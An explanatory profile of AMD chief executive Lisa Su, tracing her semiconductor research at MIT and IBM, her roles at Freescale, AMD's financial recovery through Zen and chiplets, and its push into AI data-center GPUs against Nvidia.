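# Lisa Su: from semiconductor research at MIT to chief executive of AMD

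## What did Lisa Su work on before she joined AMD?

Lisa Su is an electrical engineer who has run the American chip designer AMD since October 2014 and chaired its board since 2022. AMD makes processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centers, and its market value passed $1 trillion in September 2026. Su was born in Tainan, Taiwan, moved to the United States at three, and grew up in Queens, New York. She spent eight years at MIT and about seventeen at three other chip companies (Texas Instruments, IBM and Freescale) before AMD hired her in January 2012.

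Most of Su's early work was on how chips are physically built. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are electrical switches. The largest chips have many billions of them. Current enters a transistor at the source, crosses a short stretch of silicon called the channel, and leaves at the drain. A voltage on the gate, an electrode just above the channel, turns the current on or off. Several layers of metal wiring above the transistors, called interconnects, join them into circuits. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's or server's programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many calculations in parallel, which suits drawing images, its original use, as well as training and running AI models.

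IBM both designed and manufactured chips when Su worked there. AMD only designs them and leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC that makes chips to other firms' designs. The two jobs still overlap. In Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*, from June 2024, Su said that AMD's engineers begin by betting on technologies that can be five years or more from ready, and stay involved until the chips ship in volume "at the right yields". Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work.

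### Thin silicon at MIT

Su entered MIT in the fall of 1986, at 17. She chose electrical engineering over computer science because it was harder and because, as she told Stratechery, "you had to build things".

Su soon took a job in Professor Hank Smith's laboratory through MIT's undergraduate research program, making X-ray lithography mask blanks for a graduate student. Lithography prints a chip's pattern onto silicon by shining radiation through a stencil called a mask. A blank is the mask before the pattern is added. In *Commencement address by Lisa Su ’90, SM ’91, PhD ’94*, Su (2026) admitted that she had "absolutely no idea" at the time what the job description meant. She worked in a clean room on fragile two-inch wafers, and most of her experiments did not come out as expected.

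She earned her bachelor's degree in 1990, her master's in 1991 and her doctorate in 1994, all in electrical engineering. Dimitri Antoniadis and James Chung advised her doctoral thesis, *Extreme-submicrometer silicon-on-insulator (SOI) MOSFETs* (1994). A MOSFET is the standard kind of transistor, and "extreme-submicrometer" means its channel is far shorter than a thousandth of a millimeter.

Transistors that short leak current. When a transistor is off, an energy barrier at the edge of the source keeps electrons out of the channel. Ideally the gate alone sets the height of that barrier, and in a long transistor it mostly does, because the drain is too far away to matter. In a short one, the drain's electric field reaches across the channel and also lowers the barrier, so some current flows even when the transistor is supposed to be off. Chaudhry and Kumar (2004), in *Controlling Short-channel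 Effects in Deep Submicron SOI MOSFETs for Improved Reliability*, describe a further problem. The voltage at which the transistor turns on starts to depend on the channel's length, so tiny manufacturing differences produce transistors that behave differently.

Some of the leakage flows well below the surface, where the gate has the least influence. Silicon-on-insulator (SOI) technology eliminates that deep silicon. Engineers build the transistor in a thin silicon film on a layer of silicon dioxide, essentially glass, so the whole channel sits close to the gate. For transistors with gates of 0.25 to 0.35 micrometers, Chaudhry and Kumar give a typical film thickness of 50 to 100 nanometers, while the source and drain of an ordinary transistor of that size reach 100 to 200 nanometers down. The insulating layer also reduces the charge that each switching operation has to move, which makes circuits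 faster. SOI only partly solves the leakage problem, because some of the drain's field still passes through the insulating layer, and the full benefit requires films of 10 to 15 nanometers.

In silicon-on-insulator chips, the silicon dioxide layer that blocks stray current also traps heat in the transistor, because it conducts heat about a hundredth as well as silicon. Su worked on measuring this heating. *Prediction and Measurement of Temperature Fields in Silicon-on-Insulator Electronic Circuits*, a 1995 paper by Goodson, Flik and colleagues, including Su, describes the method in detail. No ordinary thermometer fits a channel a third of a micrometer long, so the team used the transistor's own gate, whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. They first warmed the whole wafer to known temperatures with no current flowing through the transistor, and recorded the gate's resistance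 at each. Then they ran the transistor and calculated its temperature from the gate's resistance, correcting for the ends of the gate being cooler than the middle.

At powers of 3 to 14 milliwatts, the channels ran between 5 and 130 degrees Celsius hotter than the silicon below. For a given power, some SOI transistors heated up ten times as much as ordinary ones. The paper also gives a rough scaling rule in which heating rises with the square root of the insulator's thickness and falls with the square root of the silicon film's. Halving the film's thickness therefore increases heating by about 40% for the same power, but designers want a thin film to stop the leakage.

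Su was the lead author of an earlier paper, *Measurement and Modeling of Self-Heating in SOI nMOSFETS* (Su, Chung and colleagues, 1994), which reported temperature rises above 100 kelvins in transistors running steadily, but much lower channel temperatures in switching circuits. Timing explains most of the difference. Goodson and colleagues estimated that a transistor needs about 200 nanoseconds to reach its steady temperature, whereas a typical clock cycle of the time lasted 5 nanoseconds, and the transistor conducts for only a fraction of each cycle. Engineers usually characterize transistors with steady currents, and hot silicon carries current less well, so their measurements would have made SOI look worse than it performs in a working processor. The work by Su and colleagues provided a basis for correcting those measurements. They also concluded that self-heating does not greatly shorten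 the life of the wiring.

Stratechery credits Su with "a significant role" in developing SOI, which seems fair if read narrowly. Her papers supplied measurements and models that a chipmaker would need before trusting the technology, but they don't make her its inventor, and other groups were publishing on heating in SOI transistors by 1989. In August 1998 the Dutch trade paper Computable reported that IBM planned to use SOI to make its processors 35% faster, at an initial 10% increase in production cost. By then Su had been at IBM for three years, working on a different part of the chip.

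### Copper wiring at IBM

Su's first job after MIT was on the technical staff of Texas Instruments' Semiconductor Process and Device Center, where she stayed about a year. According to Technology Magazine (2024), she moved to IBM as a staff researcher in 1995, when she was 25.

Signal delay in chip wiring was then a growing worry for the industry. A signal reaches the far end of a wire only once enough charge has built up there, and the wire's resistance slows that down. Narrower wires have more resistance, so the problem grew with each generation of smaller chips. Chipmakers had used aluminum wiring since the first integrated circuits. *Copper interconnects*, an IBM company history, reports that copper has about 40% less resistance than aluminum and that this increased processor speed by 15%.

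The second number is much smaller than the first because wiring causes only part of a chip's delay. Suppose it causes a third, so that of every 100 units of delay, 33 come from the wires and 67 from the transistors. Cutting the wires' share by 40% leaves 20, for a total of 87. A chip that takes 87 units of time instead of 100 runs about 15% faster. The one-third share is an assumption that happens to reproduce IBM's figure, and the real share varies between designs. *Lisa Su*, a 2002 profile from MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35 list, gives the gain as 10 to 20 percent, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to wiring shares of roughly 23% and 42%.

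Copper also lasts longer than aluminum. A strong current slowly pushes metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens, a process called electromigration. Andricacos's *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* (1999), an insider's account of IBM's program, reported that copper lines survived more than 100 times as long as aluminum ones in a stress test at 295°C. Semiconductor Digest reported a tenfold gain from a group at Motorola, which was working on copper at the same time. Robert Havemann, who managed interconnect development at Texas Instruments, considered durability a bigger advantage than speed.

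Chipmakers had known for decades that copper conducts well, but they avoided it because its atoms diffuse out of the wire, through the surrounding insulator and into the silicon, where they spoil the transistors. Lubomyr Romankiw, an IBM specialist in the metal, recalled its reputation as "a killer of semiconductor devices". A few stray copper atoms on a shared machine could also ruin the chips with aluminum wiring that passed through it next.

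IBM's solution combined a barrier film with an unusual way of making wires. Engineers etched trenches into the insulator, lined them with the film to keep the copper in, added a thin copper seed layer, filled the trenches by electroplating and polished off the excess. For aluminum wires, they had laid down a sheet of metal and etched away what they did not want. If copper builds up evenly on all sides of a narrow trench during plating, the growing layers meet and leave a seam or a void in the middle. Andricacos and his colleagues discovered by 1990 that certain additives in the plating solution slow the growth near the top of the trench, where the additives arrive most easily, so that the copper fills from the bottom up.

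Sources differ on how large a part Su played in this work. The White House, in a biography of her as a presidential adviser, stated that she "pioneered" new ways to connect chips with copper, though the wires actually run inside a chip. The introduction to the Stratechery interview says she led the development of copper interconnects. Carnegie Corporation's *Lisa Su* says she "helped transform industry standards". The 2002 profile in Innovators Under 35 says more specifically that she played "a critical role" and solved the problem of keeping copper impurities from contaminating the devices during production. John Kelly, a longtime head of IBM's chip work, also described her role as critical when he presented her with an industry award in 2020, according to SVMI's *AMD CEO Lisa Su gets chip industry’s highest honor*.

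Su joined IBM in 1995, too late to have started its copper program. IBM's researchers plated their first copper wafers around the turn of 1990, when she was an undergraduate, and formally adopted plating in 1991 for a planned product. The program nearly ended in 1993 and 1994, as IBM's business suffered and the company switched to a different type of transistor. By IBM's account, a small team under the research manager John Heidenreich saved the program. The team had six weeks to answer nine objections from the company's chip plant in Burlington, Vermont. IBM revived the program in 1994 and moved it from research into development.

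IBM's history names Heidenreich and Romankiw but not Su. Andricacos also leaves her out of the seven colleagues he thanks by name, though this is weak evidence because he was writing about plating. When she arrived, the invention existed and IBM had committed to it, but nobody had yet manufactured copper chips in volume, and contamination was one of the main reasons to think it might not be possible. If Su helped to solve that problem as a device physicist, it is still fair to say she played a "critical role". The words "led" and "pioneered" better describe the team that had worked on copper for years before she came.

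When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that Su had pioneered copper interconnects, she said a microprocessor with copper wiring was one of the first products she worked on, and talked about finishing it. As a young researcher, she had been ready to move on once the new ideas were in place. But she found that "the last 5%" of getting a product out was probably the hardest part, because making millions of something raises problems of yield and reliability that making five does not.

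IBM announced its copper wiring technology on September 22, 1997, although Innovators Under 35 says IBM unveiled it in 1998. Semiconductor Digest's *IBMs ASIC technology uses copper interconnects* (1997), published that November, already describes pilot production in East Fishkill, New York. Andricacos dates the first shipments to customers to June 1998, and IBM dates the first copper PowerPC processors to that September. Those processors ran at up to 400 megahertz, compared with 300 for the aluminum version. Copper became the industry's standard wiring over the next decade.

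### Gerstner, emerging products and the Cell chip

IBM tended to identify promising employees early and ask what they wanted to become. Su could choose between management and a technical track that led to the rank of IBM Fellow. She told Stratechery that she tried management because she did not think she was smart enough to join Fellows like Bob Dennard, whose rules for shrinking transistors had guided the industry for decades. In 2000 she became technical assistant to IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, for a year.

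Su had been out of school for about five years and had done almost nothing but engineering. It struck her that Gerstner spent most of his time on customers and on where the market was heading. In return, she explained technology to him, including the music-sharing service Napster, which led them both to think about digital copyright. In a 2020 conversation with Kelly in Fierce Electronics' *Lisa Su*, she said Gerstner had taught her to "connect the dots" between a technology and its effect on customers.

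She next became director of emerging products, initially with no staff. She hired ten people to work on low-power chips, broadband chips and biochips, and the group's first product was a microprocessor that extended the battery life of handheld organizers and cell phones. A colleague, Scottie Ginn, told Innovators Under 35 that Su had become an IBM executive in five years, "quicker than anyone I've ever seen".

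She then represented IBM in a much larger project with Sony and Toshiba. Ken Kutaragi, the head of Sony's PlayStation business, wanted a thousandfold improvement in the performance of game-console processors. "We started with a clean sheet of paper," Su said in 2001, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO Lisa Su reminisces about designing the PS3's infamous Cell processor* (2024). The project produced Cell, the PlayStation 3's processor, which combined a conventional processor and eight simpler ones for fast parallel arithmetic on one chip. Each of the eight worked from its own small memory, so programmers had to split up their software and move the data in and out themselves.

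Cell was very fast on software written for it, but few developers enjoyed writing that software. Games developed for several consoles at once often ran worse on the PlayStation 3 than they should have, although some of the best-looking games of the period were Sony exclusives by teams that had mastered the chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the PlayStation 3 lost that console generation to Nintendo's Wii and Microsoft's Xbox 360.

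Su's responsibility for that was limited, as far as one can tell. According to Stratechery's introduction to its interview with her, she led the team that created Cell. In the interview, Su attributed the outcome to architectural decisions, which she said stem from what the customer is trying to achieve, and maintained that the chip "was certainly successful" from a business standpoint. The interviewer then argued that rising development costs had made studios unwilling to tailor games to one unusual processor. Tom's Hardware wrongly attributes this argument to Su. She partly agreed with it, saying that "if you look in hindsight, programmability is so important." She added that success on the first day takes both hardware and software, and cited the PlayStation 4 and 5, whose chips AMD supplied, as consoles that got the balance right.

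### Freescale

In 2006 IBM made Su vice president of its Semiconductor Research and Development Center. Business Roundtable's *Dr. Lisa Su, Chair and Chief Executive Officer, AMD* says she was responsible for the company's silicon research and development. She left the next year. She had concluded that a "semiconductor person" needed to work at a semiconductor company, and IBM was a computer and services company that also made chips.

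Su joined Freescale Semiconductor, Motorola's former chip division, as chief technology officer in charge of research and development. Within a few years she became senior vice president and general manager of networking and multimedia, responsible for the group's strategy, marketing and engineering. The group sold embedded processors, which are chips built into equipment other than general-purpose computers. Its communications processors handled data traffic in network equipment, and its applications processors ran the software on consumer and other devices.

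The change of job was deliberate. "I want to drive outcomes," she told Stratechery, and good technology would not produce them without the right business strategy. But Freescale's embedded chips were quite different from the fast general-purpose processors she had worked on at IBM, and AMD was one of the few American companies still making those. She also thought she could make a difference at AMD, though she found on arriving that she had a lot to learn about its markets.

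## How did AMD recover after she became chief executive?

Su joined AMD to run its businesses rather than its engineering. She became senior vice president and general manager of global business units on January 3, 2012, reporting to the chief executive, Rory Read (AMD, 2011). She was responsible for product strategy and business plans across PC processors, graphics and game consoles. She told Stratechery that PCs made up more than 90% of the business when she arrived, and PC demand can swing sharply.

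### The company she took over

AMD lost $1.18 billion in 2012, mostly because of its supply agreement with GlobalFoundries, the foundry it had created in 2009 by spinning off its factories with backing from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment company. The agreement required AMD to buy nearly all its CPUs from GlobalFoundries and commit to minimum volumes. In December 2012, AMD agreed to pay $320 million to get out of part of its commitment for a single quarter. In its annual report for 2015 (*10-K*), AMD attributed charges of $703 million and $273 million to two changes made to the agreement in 2012, which together equal about four-fifths of that year's loss.

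Su's predecessor, Read, responded by cutting costs and delaying debt repayments. According to TIME's late 2024 profile of Su, AMD had dismissed a quarter of its staff and sold and leased back its Austin offices by the time she took over. AMD (2014) reported that it had reduced operating spending by about 30% since 2012 and rearranged its debt so that no significant amount came due until 2019. That gave Su about the five years she thought the recovery would take.

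AMD promoted her to chief operating officer in June 2014, filling a post that had been vacant for some time (Smith, 2014, *AMD Appoints Dr. Lisa Su as President & CEO*). She replaced Read as chief executive on October 8. AMD ended that year with $2.2 billion of debt and $1 billion in cash. Its shares had been trading around $3, and its share of the data-center processor market was so small that executives rounded it down to zero.

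The figures below for 2011 to 2014 come from AMD's 10-K for 2015, and those for 2015 to 2019 come from its filing for 2019. The rest come from AMD's announced results for 2020 and its *Record full year revenue of $23.6 Billion up 44% year-over-year* (2023). AMD restated its 2016 and 2017 figures under a later accounting rule.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Net profit or loss ($ million) | Notable special items |
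|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6,568 | 491 | $492 million accounting gain on the GlobalFoundries stake |
| 2012 | 5,422 | −1,183 | $976 million of GlobalFoundries charges |
| 2013 | 5,299 | −83 | |
| 2014 | 5,506 | −403 | $233 million write-down of goodwill in PC and graphics chips |
| 2015 | 3,991 | −660 | $76 million cost of leaving a server business |
| 2016 | 4,319 | −498 | $340 million GlobalFoundries charge |
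| 2017 | 5,253 | −33 | |
| 2018 | 6,475 | 337 | |
| 2019 | 6,731 | 341 | $176 million loss on retiring debt early |
| 2020 | 9,763 | 2,490 | $1,301 million tax benefit |
| 2021 | 16,434 | 3,162 | |
| 2022 | 23,601 | 1,320 | First year including Xilinx |

AMD lost money in each of Su's first three full years as chief executive, nearly $1.2 billion in total. Revenue in 2015 was 28% lower than in 2014, and lower than in any year under Read. AMD's shares fell from a close of $5.73 in June 2012 to $2.47 in June 2015, according to the filings that CapEdge (2016) compared.

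### Consoles, cuts and no phones

Su told Stratechery that AMD lacked a clear strategy and an organization able to carry one out. Her plan had three parts: build great products, get closer to customers and simplify the business. Some directors wanted AMD to make low-power processors for phones, the growth market of the time. Su refused because other companies were much better at phones, while AMD had both fast CPUs and fast GPUs.

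AMD simplified its business in 2015 by giving up some products and operations. It stopped building dense server systems, a business it had entered by buying SeaMicro, and cut about 5% of its workforce. At an investor day that May, it also dropped Skybridge, a plan for two families of chips that would fit the same socket (AnandTech, 2015). One family would have used x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's PC processors, and the other would have used Arm, the set common in phones. In October AMD agreed to sell 85% of its chip assembly and testing operations in China and Malaysia, from which it expected about $320 million in cash after taxes and expenses.

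One of Su's first moves as chief executive was to call Forrest Norrod, who had just quit as an executive at Dell. He was in AMD's Austin offices the next day and took over its server business. Norrod believed that server chips had improved more slowly since AMD let Intel dominate the market, and that this hurt buyers.

AMD would not have a competitive processor for years, and game consoles supplied much of its revenue in the meantime. Sony and Microsoft both chose semi-custom chips, which AMD adapts from its own designs for a single customer, for the consoles they launched in 2013. Each chip combined a CPU and a GPU. Su thought AMD was the only company that both owned these technologies and was willing to put huge teams on customizing them. Developers also already knew the x86 architecture well, which had not been true of Cell, the processor in Sony's previous console.

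AMD's results support TIME's claim that console deals kept the company afloat. TIME says Su signed those deals as chief executive, but the consoles of 2013 came out before she took that job. She had overseen the console business since January 2012. In 2015, sales of PC processors and graphics fell 42%, while the segment containing consoles fell only 8%, and AMD reported record shipments of semi-custom chips for the year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2016 was up 23% on a year earlier, which AMD (2016) attributed mainly to record semi-custom sales.

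But console chips earn thin margins. In 2015, AMD kept only 27 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, before paying for research or interest. So the consoles slowed the losses but did not end them, and AMD also raised money in other ways. In September 2016 it issued $805 million of notes that lenders could later convert into shares at $8 each, and a license to Chinese partners that year brought in $293 million.

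### Zen

AMD was waiting for Zen, the CPU design it introduced in 2017 as Ryzen for personal computers and EPYC for servers. Zen replaced the Bulldozer family, which had done badly against Intel.

AMD began developing Zen before Su became chief executive. In Cutress's *AnandTech Interviews Mike Clark, AMD's Chief Architect of Zen* (2021), Clark said he was there "in 2012 on the first day" and chose the name for the balance he wanted between speed, power and size. In August 2016, he and a colleague told eWEEK that they had taken on the challenge four years earlier. In AMD's *Innovation and Competition Return to High-Performance PCs March 2nd*, from February 2017, Su said development began "four years ago", or around the start of 2013. On any of these dates, Read was chief executive and Su was running the business units.

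Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer and a former IBM colleague of Su's, set the direction. He hired Jim Keller, a celebrated processor designer who came from Apple in August 2012 and left in September 2015. In Cutress's *An AnandTech Interview with Jim Keller* (2021), Keller recalled insisting on authority over the engineers as well as the design, because he did not want to be an architect who had to argue with a vice president. Papermaster agreed to try it. Keller began with about 500 people and had 2,400 when he left, mostly because AMD moved existing teams under him. He hired hardly anyone, since the good engineers were already there. He made engineers justify keeping an old method, when previously they had to justify adopting a new one.

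Asked whether he was the father of Zen, Keller said "perhaps one of the uncles". Clark, the lead architect from start to finish, was willing to be called the father but stressed how many others had worked on it, starting with Suzanne Plummer, who managed the team. Su gave a similar answer in Cutress's *Making AMD Tick* (2017), crediting Papermaster with "incredible vision" and describing Keller as part of it. She said Papermaster had been very clear about how much money he needed, and that AMD cut other projects while it invested in the future.

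Su's clearest contribution to Zen was probably its funding. Cutress suggested to Clark that AMD had protected the CPU budget from the rest of the struggling company, and Clark replied that a project with such a long lead time needed that protection. Even so, many engineers left, some because they thought the goal was impossible.

AMD's target for its Zen processor cores was a 40% increase in the number of instructions completed per clock cycle. TIME says that Su asked her engineers for a chip 40% faster than the last one, but a processor's speed is roughly instructions per cycle multiplied by cycles per second, and the target covered only the first. HotHardware's *AMD Claims Zen Processor Cores Will Compete With Intel* reports that Papermaster announced the target at the May 2015 investor day. In AMD (2016), he added that power consumption would stay in line with the previous generation's.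 Clark (2016) presented slides that used Excavator, the last of the Bulldozer family, as the baseline. Clark also mentioned the 40% when recalling early arguments over the design, so the target may well predate Su's promotion.

Much of the arguing was about two features. One was simultaneous multithreading, which lets a core work on a second stream of instructions when the first leaves parts of it idle. The other was a micro-op cache, a small memory that holds instructions the core has already translated into its internal form, so it doesn't have to translate them again. AMD had shipped neither in this form, and a lot of people expected a disaster if one core had both. Clark argued that the team had already learned much of what multithreading required from Bulldozer, and that a canceled project had included a similar cache. He thought Zen would miss its target without the cache.

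The first chips back from the factory ran only when very cold. Condensation built up on them, and Clark had to keep stopping to let them dry before he could test the next fix. Cutress (2017) reported in *AMD Launches Ryzen* that by the launch in February 2017, instructions per clock had improved by 52% over Excavator. A program would therefore run 52% faster at the same clock speed, or about 37% faster if the new chip's clock were 10% slower (1.52 × 0.9 ≈ 1.37). The 52% figure was AMD's own and Excavator was a weak baseline, but the gain comfortably beat a target that some of the company's engineers had resigned over.

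### Chiplets

Zen is the design of AMD's processor core. Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that share a package and work as a single processor. TIME merges the two ideas when it describes chiplets as the architecture of the new Zen chip. The first Ryzen 7 had all eight of its cores on one piece of silicon, while the first EPYC joined four such pieces to make 32 cores.

The argument for chiplets starts with the fact that smaller chips are less likely to contain defects. Defects occur more or less at random across a silicon wafer, and a single one can ruin a chip. If there are D defects per square centimeter on average and a chip's area is A square centimeters, the chance that it has none is e^(−DA). If D is 0.1, a chip of 800 square millimeters, or 8 square centimeters, has an e^(−0.8), or 45%, chance of working. For a chip of 200 square millimeters, the chance is e^(−0.2), or 82%.

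Each working large chip takes about 1,780 square millimeters of silicon (800 ÷ 0.45). Four working small chips with the same total area take about 980 (4 × 200 ÷ 0.82), or 45% less. This comparison does not include the cost of packaging.

The saving depends on testing the small chips before joining them. If AMD packaged four untested ones, the chance that all four worked would be 0.82 to the fourth power, or 45%, the same as for the large chip. With testing, a defect wastes 200 square millimeters of silicon instead of 800.

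Real chiplets also need extra circuits to communicate with each other. The first EPYC had four chiplets of 213 square millimeters each, or 852 in total, about 10% more than one large chip would have needed, according to AMD engineers quoted by The Next Platform. AMD estimated that the design still cut the cost of the silicon by 41%, according to 3D InCites. With AMD's areas and again 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the simple formula gives a saving of about 37%, and with 0.11 defects it gives AMD's 41%. AMD used its own yield model and historical defect data, so an exact match means little, but the estimate is clearly plausible.

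Cost was one reason for using chiplets. Another, Su told Stratechery, was that AMD needed to bring something different to the market. She remembered asking Papermaster and the architects whether this was the moment to bet the company on chiplets. Competitors mocked the result as chips glued together. Su was more guarded in public at the time. In March 2017, months before the first EPYC came out, she told Cutress only that there was "a case to be made" for putting several chips in one package.

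She has also admitted that the first generation was "okay" and had "programming model issues". She did not say what they were, but one probably came from the chip's layout. Each of the four chiplets had its own two connections to memory, so a core had to wait longer for data in memory attached to a different chiplet. Software therefore ran best when it kept data close to the core using it. Cell had given programmers a much more severe version of this problem.

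The second generation, based on Zen 2, instead put the cores on small chiplets made with a new 7-nanometer process, and the connections to memory and other devices on a separate chip made with an older, cheaper 14-nanometer process. (The numbers name manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers are newer.) Circuits that send signals off the chip hardly shrink with a newer process, so paying for 7-nanometer versions would have gained little. In Tech Design Forum's *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors*, the AMD engineer Sam Naffziger explained that a 48-core processor on a single 7-nanometer chip would have cost twice as much as one built from chiplets. A 64-core processor could not be made on a single chip at all, but using chiplets, AMD sold a 64-core EPYC from 2019. AMD could also make cheaper models by leaving out some chiplets, whereas a bigger competitor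 would design a separate chip for each part of the market.

### From GlobalFoundries to TSMC

Those 7-nanometer chiplets came from TSMC. Su considered GlobalFoundries a good partner, but said that a foundry needs scale to manufacture at the leading edge and that GlobalFoundries did not have enough. In 2016 AMD took a $340 million charge for amending the old supply agreement again, which gave it more freedom to use other foundries. The charge consisted of a $100 million payment and a $240 million warrant, which gave a Mubadala company that was already AMD's largest shareholder the right to buy more shares at a set price. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometer production in 2018, which Su called "a very good decision for both of us".

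The Stratechery interviewer asked whether the agreement had pushed AMD into chiplets, which let the company split an order between two foundries. "Not at all," Su answered. She would not divide the credit between AMD's designs and TSMC's manufacturing, calling the two "inextricably linked" because a company that takes big risks in design wants to be sure of the manufacturing.

### Intel's delays and the server market

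Intel made its own processors, and for decades its factories had usually been the most advanced. Then its 10-nanometer process, roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometer process, arrived years late, which delayed its new server processors. AMD's chips, which had long been less well made than Intel's, were now better made.

Clark's recollections are strong evidence of how much Intel's stumble mattered. He said the team knew that even if Zen succeeded, Intel "may still be ahead of us when the first one comes out" if it kept to its course. AMD planned to use the first Zen as a solid base and to compete for the lead with Zen 2 and Zen 3. Nobody at AMD was counting on Intel to stumble, and if it had not, the plan would presumably have made AMD a respectable second-place company.

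Su explains the recovery mainly through AMD's customers, especially the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run enormous data centers. She said the best product wins with hyperscalers, which is not necessarily true in most markets. They buy so many processors that they can work out what one will be worth over its lifetime and fix gaps in the software themselves. They also do not switch suppliers because of one good chip. By her account, their reaction to the first Zen was "okay, that's pretty good"; Zen 2 was better and Zen 3 "much, much better".

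Between 2017 and 2019, AMD's revenue from PC processors and graphics rose from $3.0 billion to $4.7 billion. Revenue from the segment that included server and console chips fell from $2.3 billion to $2.0 billion, because console sales fell by more than EPYC server sales grew. Ryzen therefore drove the first part of the recovery. AMD was already profitable in 2018, before it had a 7-nanometer processor to sell, which suggests that Intel's troubles were not the only cause, although Intel would have had a newer process on the market by then if it had kept to its schedule.

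AMD's share of the data-center processor market rose from about zero in 2014 to 34% in late 2024, according to TIME. Its share of all CPUs rose more slowly, from 10% when the first Zen appeared to 25% when Zen 5 was introduced in 2024, according to Computer Enhance's *An Interview with Zen Chief Architect Mike Clark*. The steeper rise in data centers would make sense if Su is right about hyperscalers or if Intel's delays hurt it most in servers, so the shares alone can't settle the question. Most likely, Zen would have made AMD profitable even without Intel's delays, and those delays account for much of the size and speed of AMD's later growth.

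In February 2022 AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx, which makes chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. These chips are used in equipment such as telecommunications gear, so the deal further reduced AMD's dependence on PCs. Xilinx's sales contributed part of AMD's 44% revenue growth that year, and the accounting costs of the acquisition caused much of the 58% fall in net profit. On AMD's adjusted measure, which excludes such costs, profit rose 60% to $5.5 billion.

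AMD's market value passed Intel's for the first time the same year. Norrod told TIME that hardly anyone in the industry would have believed this possible a few years before. Part of the increase came from the purchase of Xilinx, which AMD paid for in newly issued shares. But AMD's business was also growing while Intel's shrank. HotHardware's *AMD Posts Record Revenue On EPYC Data Center Momentum* reported that Intel's revenue fell 20% in 2022.

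## How has she built AMD's business in AI chips?

AMD had sold GPUs for games since 2006, when it bought the graphics company ATI. Su told Stratechery that AMD's serious push into GPUs for heavier computing began in about 2017. She and Papermaster thought that CPUs and GPUs designed together would make better systems, and the first buyers they had in mind were national laboratories. TIME traces the effort further back, to a team Su set up early in her time as chief executive to explore a chip for the first exascale supercomputer, a machine that performs a quintillion (10^18) operations per second. On either account, AMD was designing GPUs primarily for supercomputers, with AI also part of the plan, years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

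### Two chips from one design

In 2023 AMD introduced the MI300 series of Instinct, its line of data-center GPUs. Because AMD assembled the MI300 from chiplets, it could sell two versions. The MI300A, for scientific computing, combines six GPU chiplets with three CPU chiplets. The MI300X, for AI, replaces the CPU chiplets with two more GPU chiplets.

Scientific computing and AI need different levels of numerical precision. Rounding errors build up over the many repeated calculations in a physics simulation, so scientists usually store each number in 64 bits. AI models still work well with 16 bits or even 8, and a chip can process far more of these shorter numbers each second. Su said the move to lower precision was "strikingly fast" but not uncomfortable.

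AMD still splits the line, with the MI455X as the version for AI. On its November 2026 earnings call, which appears in Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), Su said the new MI430X had nearly nine times the 64-bit performance of a competitor's chip. A planned European supercomputer, LUMI-AI, will use the MI430X.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs on more than 44,000 of AMD's MI300A chips. In November 2024 it became the most powerful supercomputer in the world, displacing another machine built on AMD chips. According to TIME, everyone on Earth doing one calculation per second would need over 480 years to match one minute of its work, which implies roughly 2 quintillion operations per second. Su visited the laboratories several times and called the chips the most complex thing AMD had ever built.

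With the MI300X, AMD entered a much bigger market. Its projected revenue from AI chips rose from almost nothing to $5 billion in 2024, about 5% of the market that year. In the third quarter alone, Nvidia made about 95% of the $32 billion in sales of AI data-center GPUs. In November 2024 AMD announced that it would lay off 4% of its staff and described the cuts as a restructuring to focus on AI.

### Nvidia's head start in software

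Su gives Nvidia a lot of credit for investing in AI long before it was clear where the field was going. AMD was investing too, she told Stratechery, but it was also rebuilding its CPU business.

The most lasting result of Nvidia's early investment is its software. Programmers rarely write instructions for a GPU directly. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which runs each step of a calculation with a routine tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia's routines are part of CUDA, software that works only on its own GPUs. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open source. A PyTorch program can in principle run on either company's chips, and Su is counting on developers to write in such frameworks because they want a choice of suppliers. But the program runs only as fast as the chip's routines allow, and a faulty routine can crash it.

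Inference, which means running a trained model, was an easier market for AMD to enter than training. The MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's H100 has 80. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one MI300X but needs two H100s. Training is harder because it can require thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can stop the whole job.

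In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis published results from five months of training tests comparing the MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200. The MI300X was rated at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for Nvidia's chips. On matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, it reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its rating, while Nvidia's chips reached about 720 trillion, or 73%. With 8-bit numbers, AMD's chip reached about 990 trillion and Nvidia's about 1,280 trillion. AMD's public software had so many bugs that SemiAnalysis found training impossible without help. The testers relied on fixes from AMD engineers and a special version of the software that took about five hours to build.

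Six months earlier, Su had told Stratechery that AMD was seeing "excellent out-of-box performance" and that "things just run". That wasn't true of training with the software AMD offered to everyone, though it may have been true for large customers, whose engineers worked closely with AMD's on particular models. Su spoke with SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, the day after the tests came out. She then thanked him publicly and acknowledged that AMD had done a lot of work for individual customers and had much more to do for everybody else. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis credited AMD with a new sense of urgency about its software.

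In 2026 AMD released ROCm 10, which starts large clusters faster and handles faults better during long jobs. It can also use AI agents to find and remove bottlenecks in a customer's program, which Su said cuts weeks of engineering to hours. She also said an Anthropic engineer used Claude to get the company's latest model running well on a rack of MI355X chips in a weekend. These examples come from the seller, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because the advantage of Nvidia's CUDA depends partly on how much skilled work it takes to move software to another chip, and AI is reducing that work. AI should also help Nvidia's other rivals, including cloud companies with their own chips.

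### Open standards and complete racks

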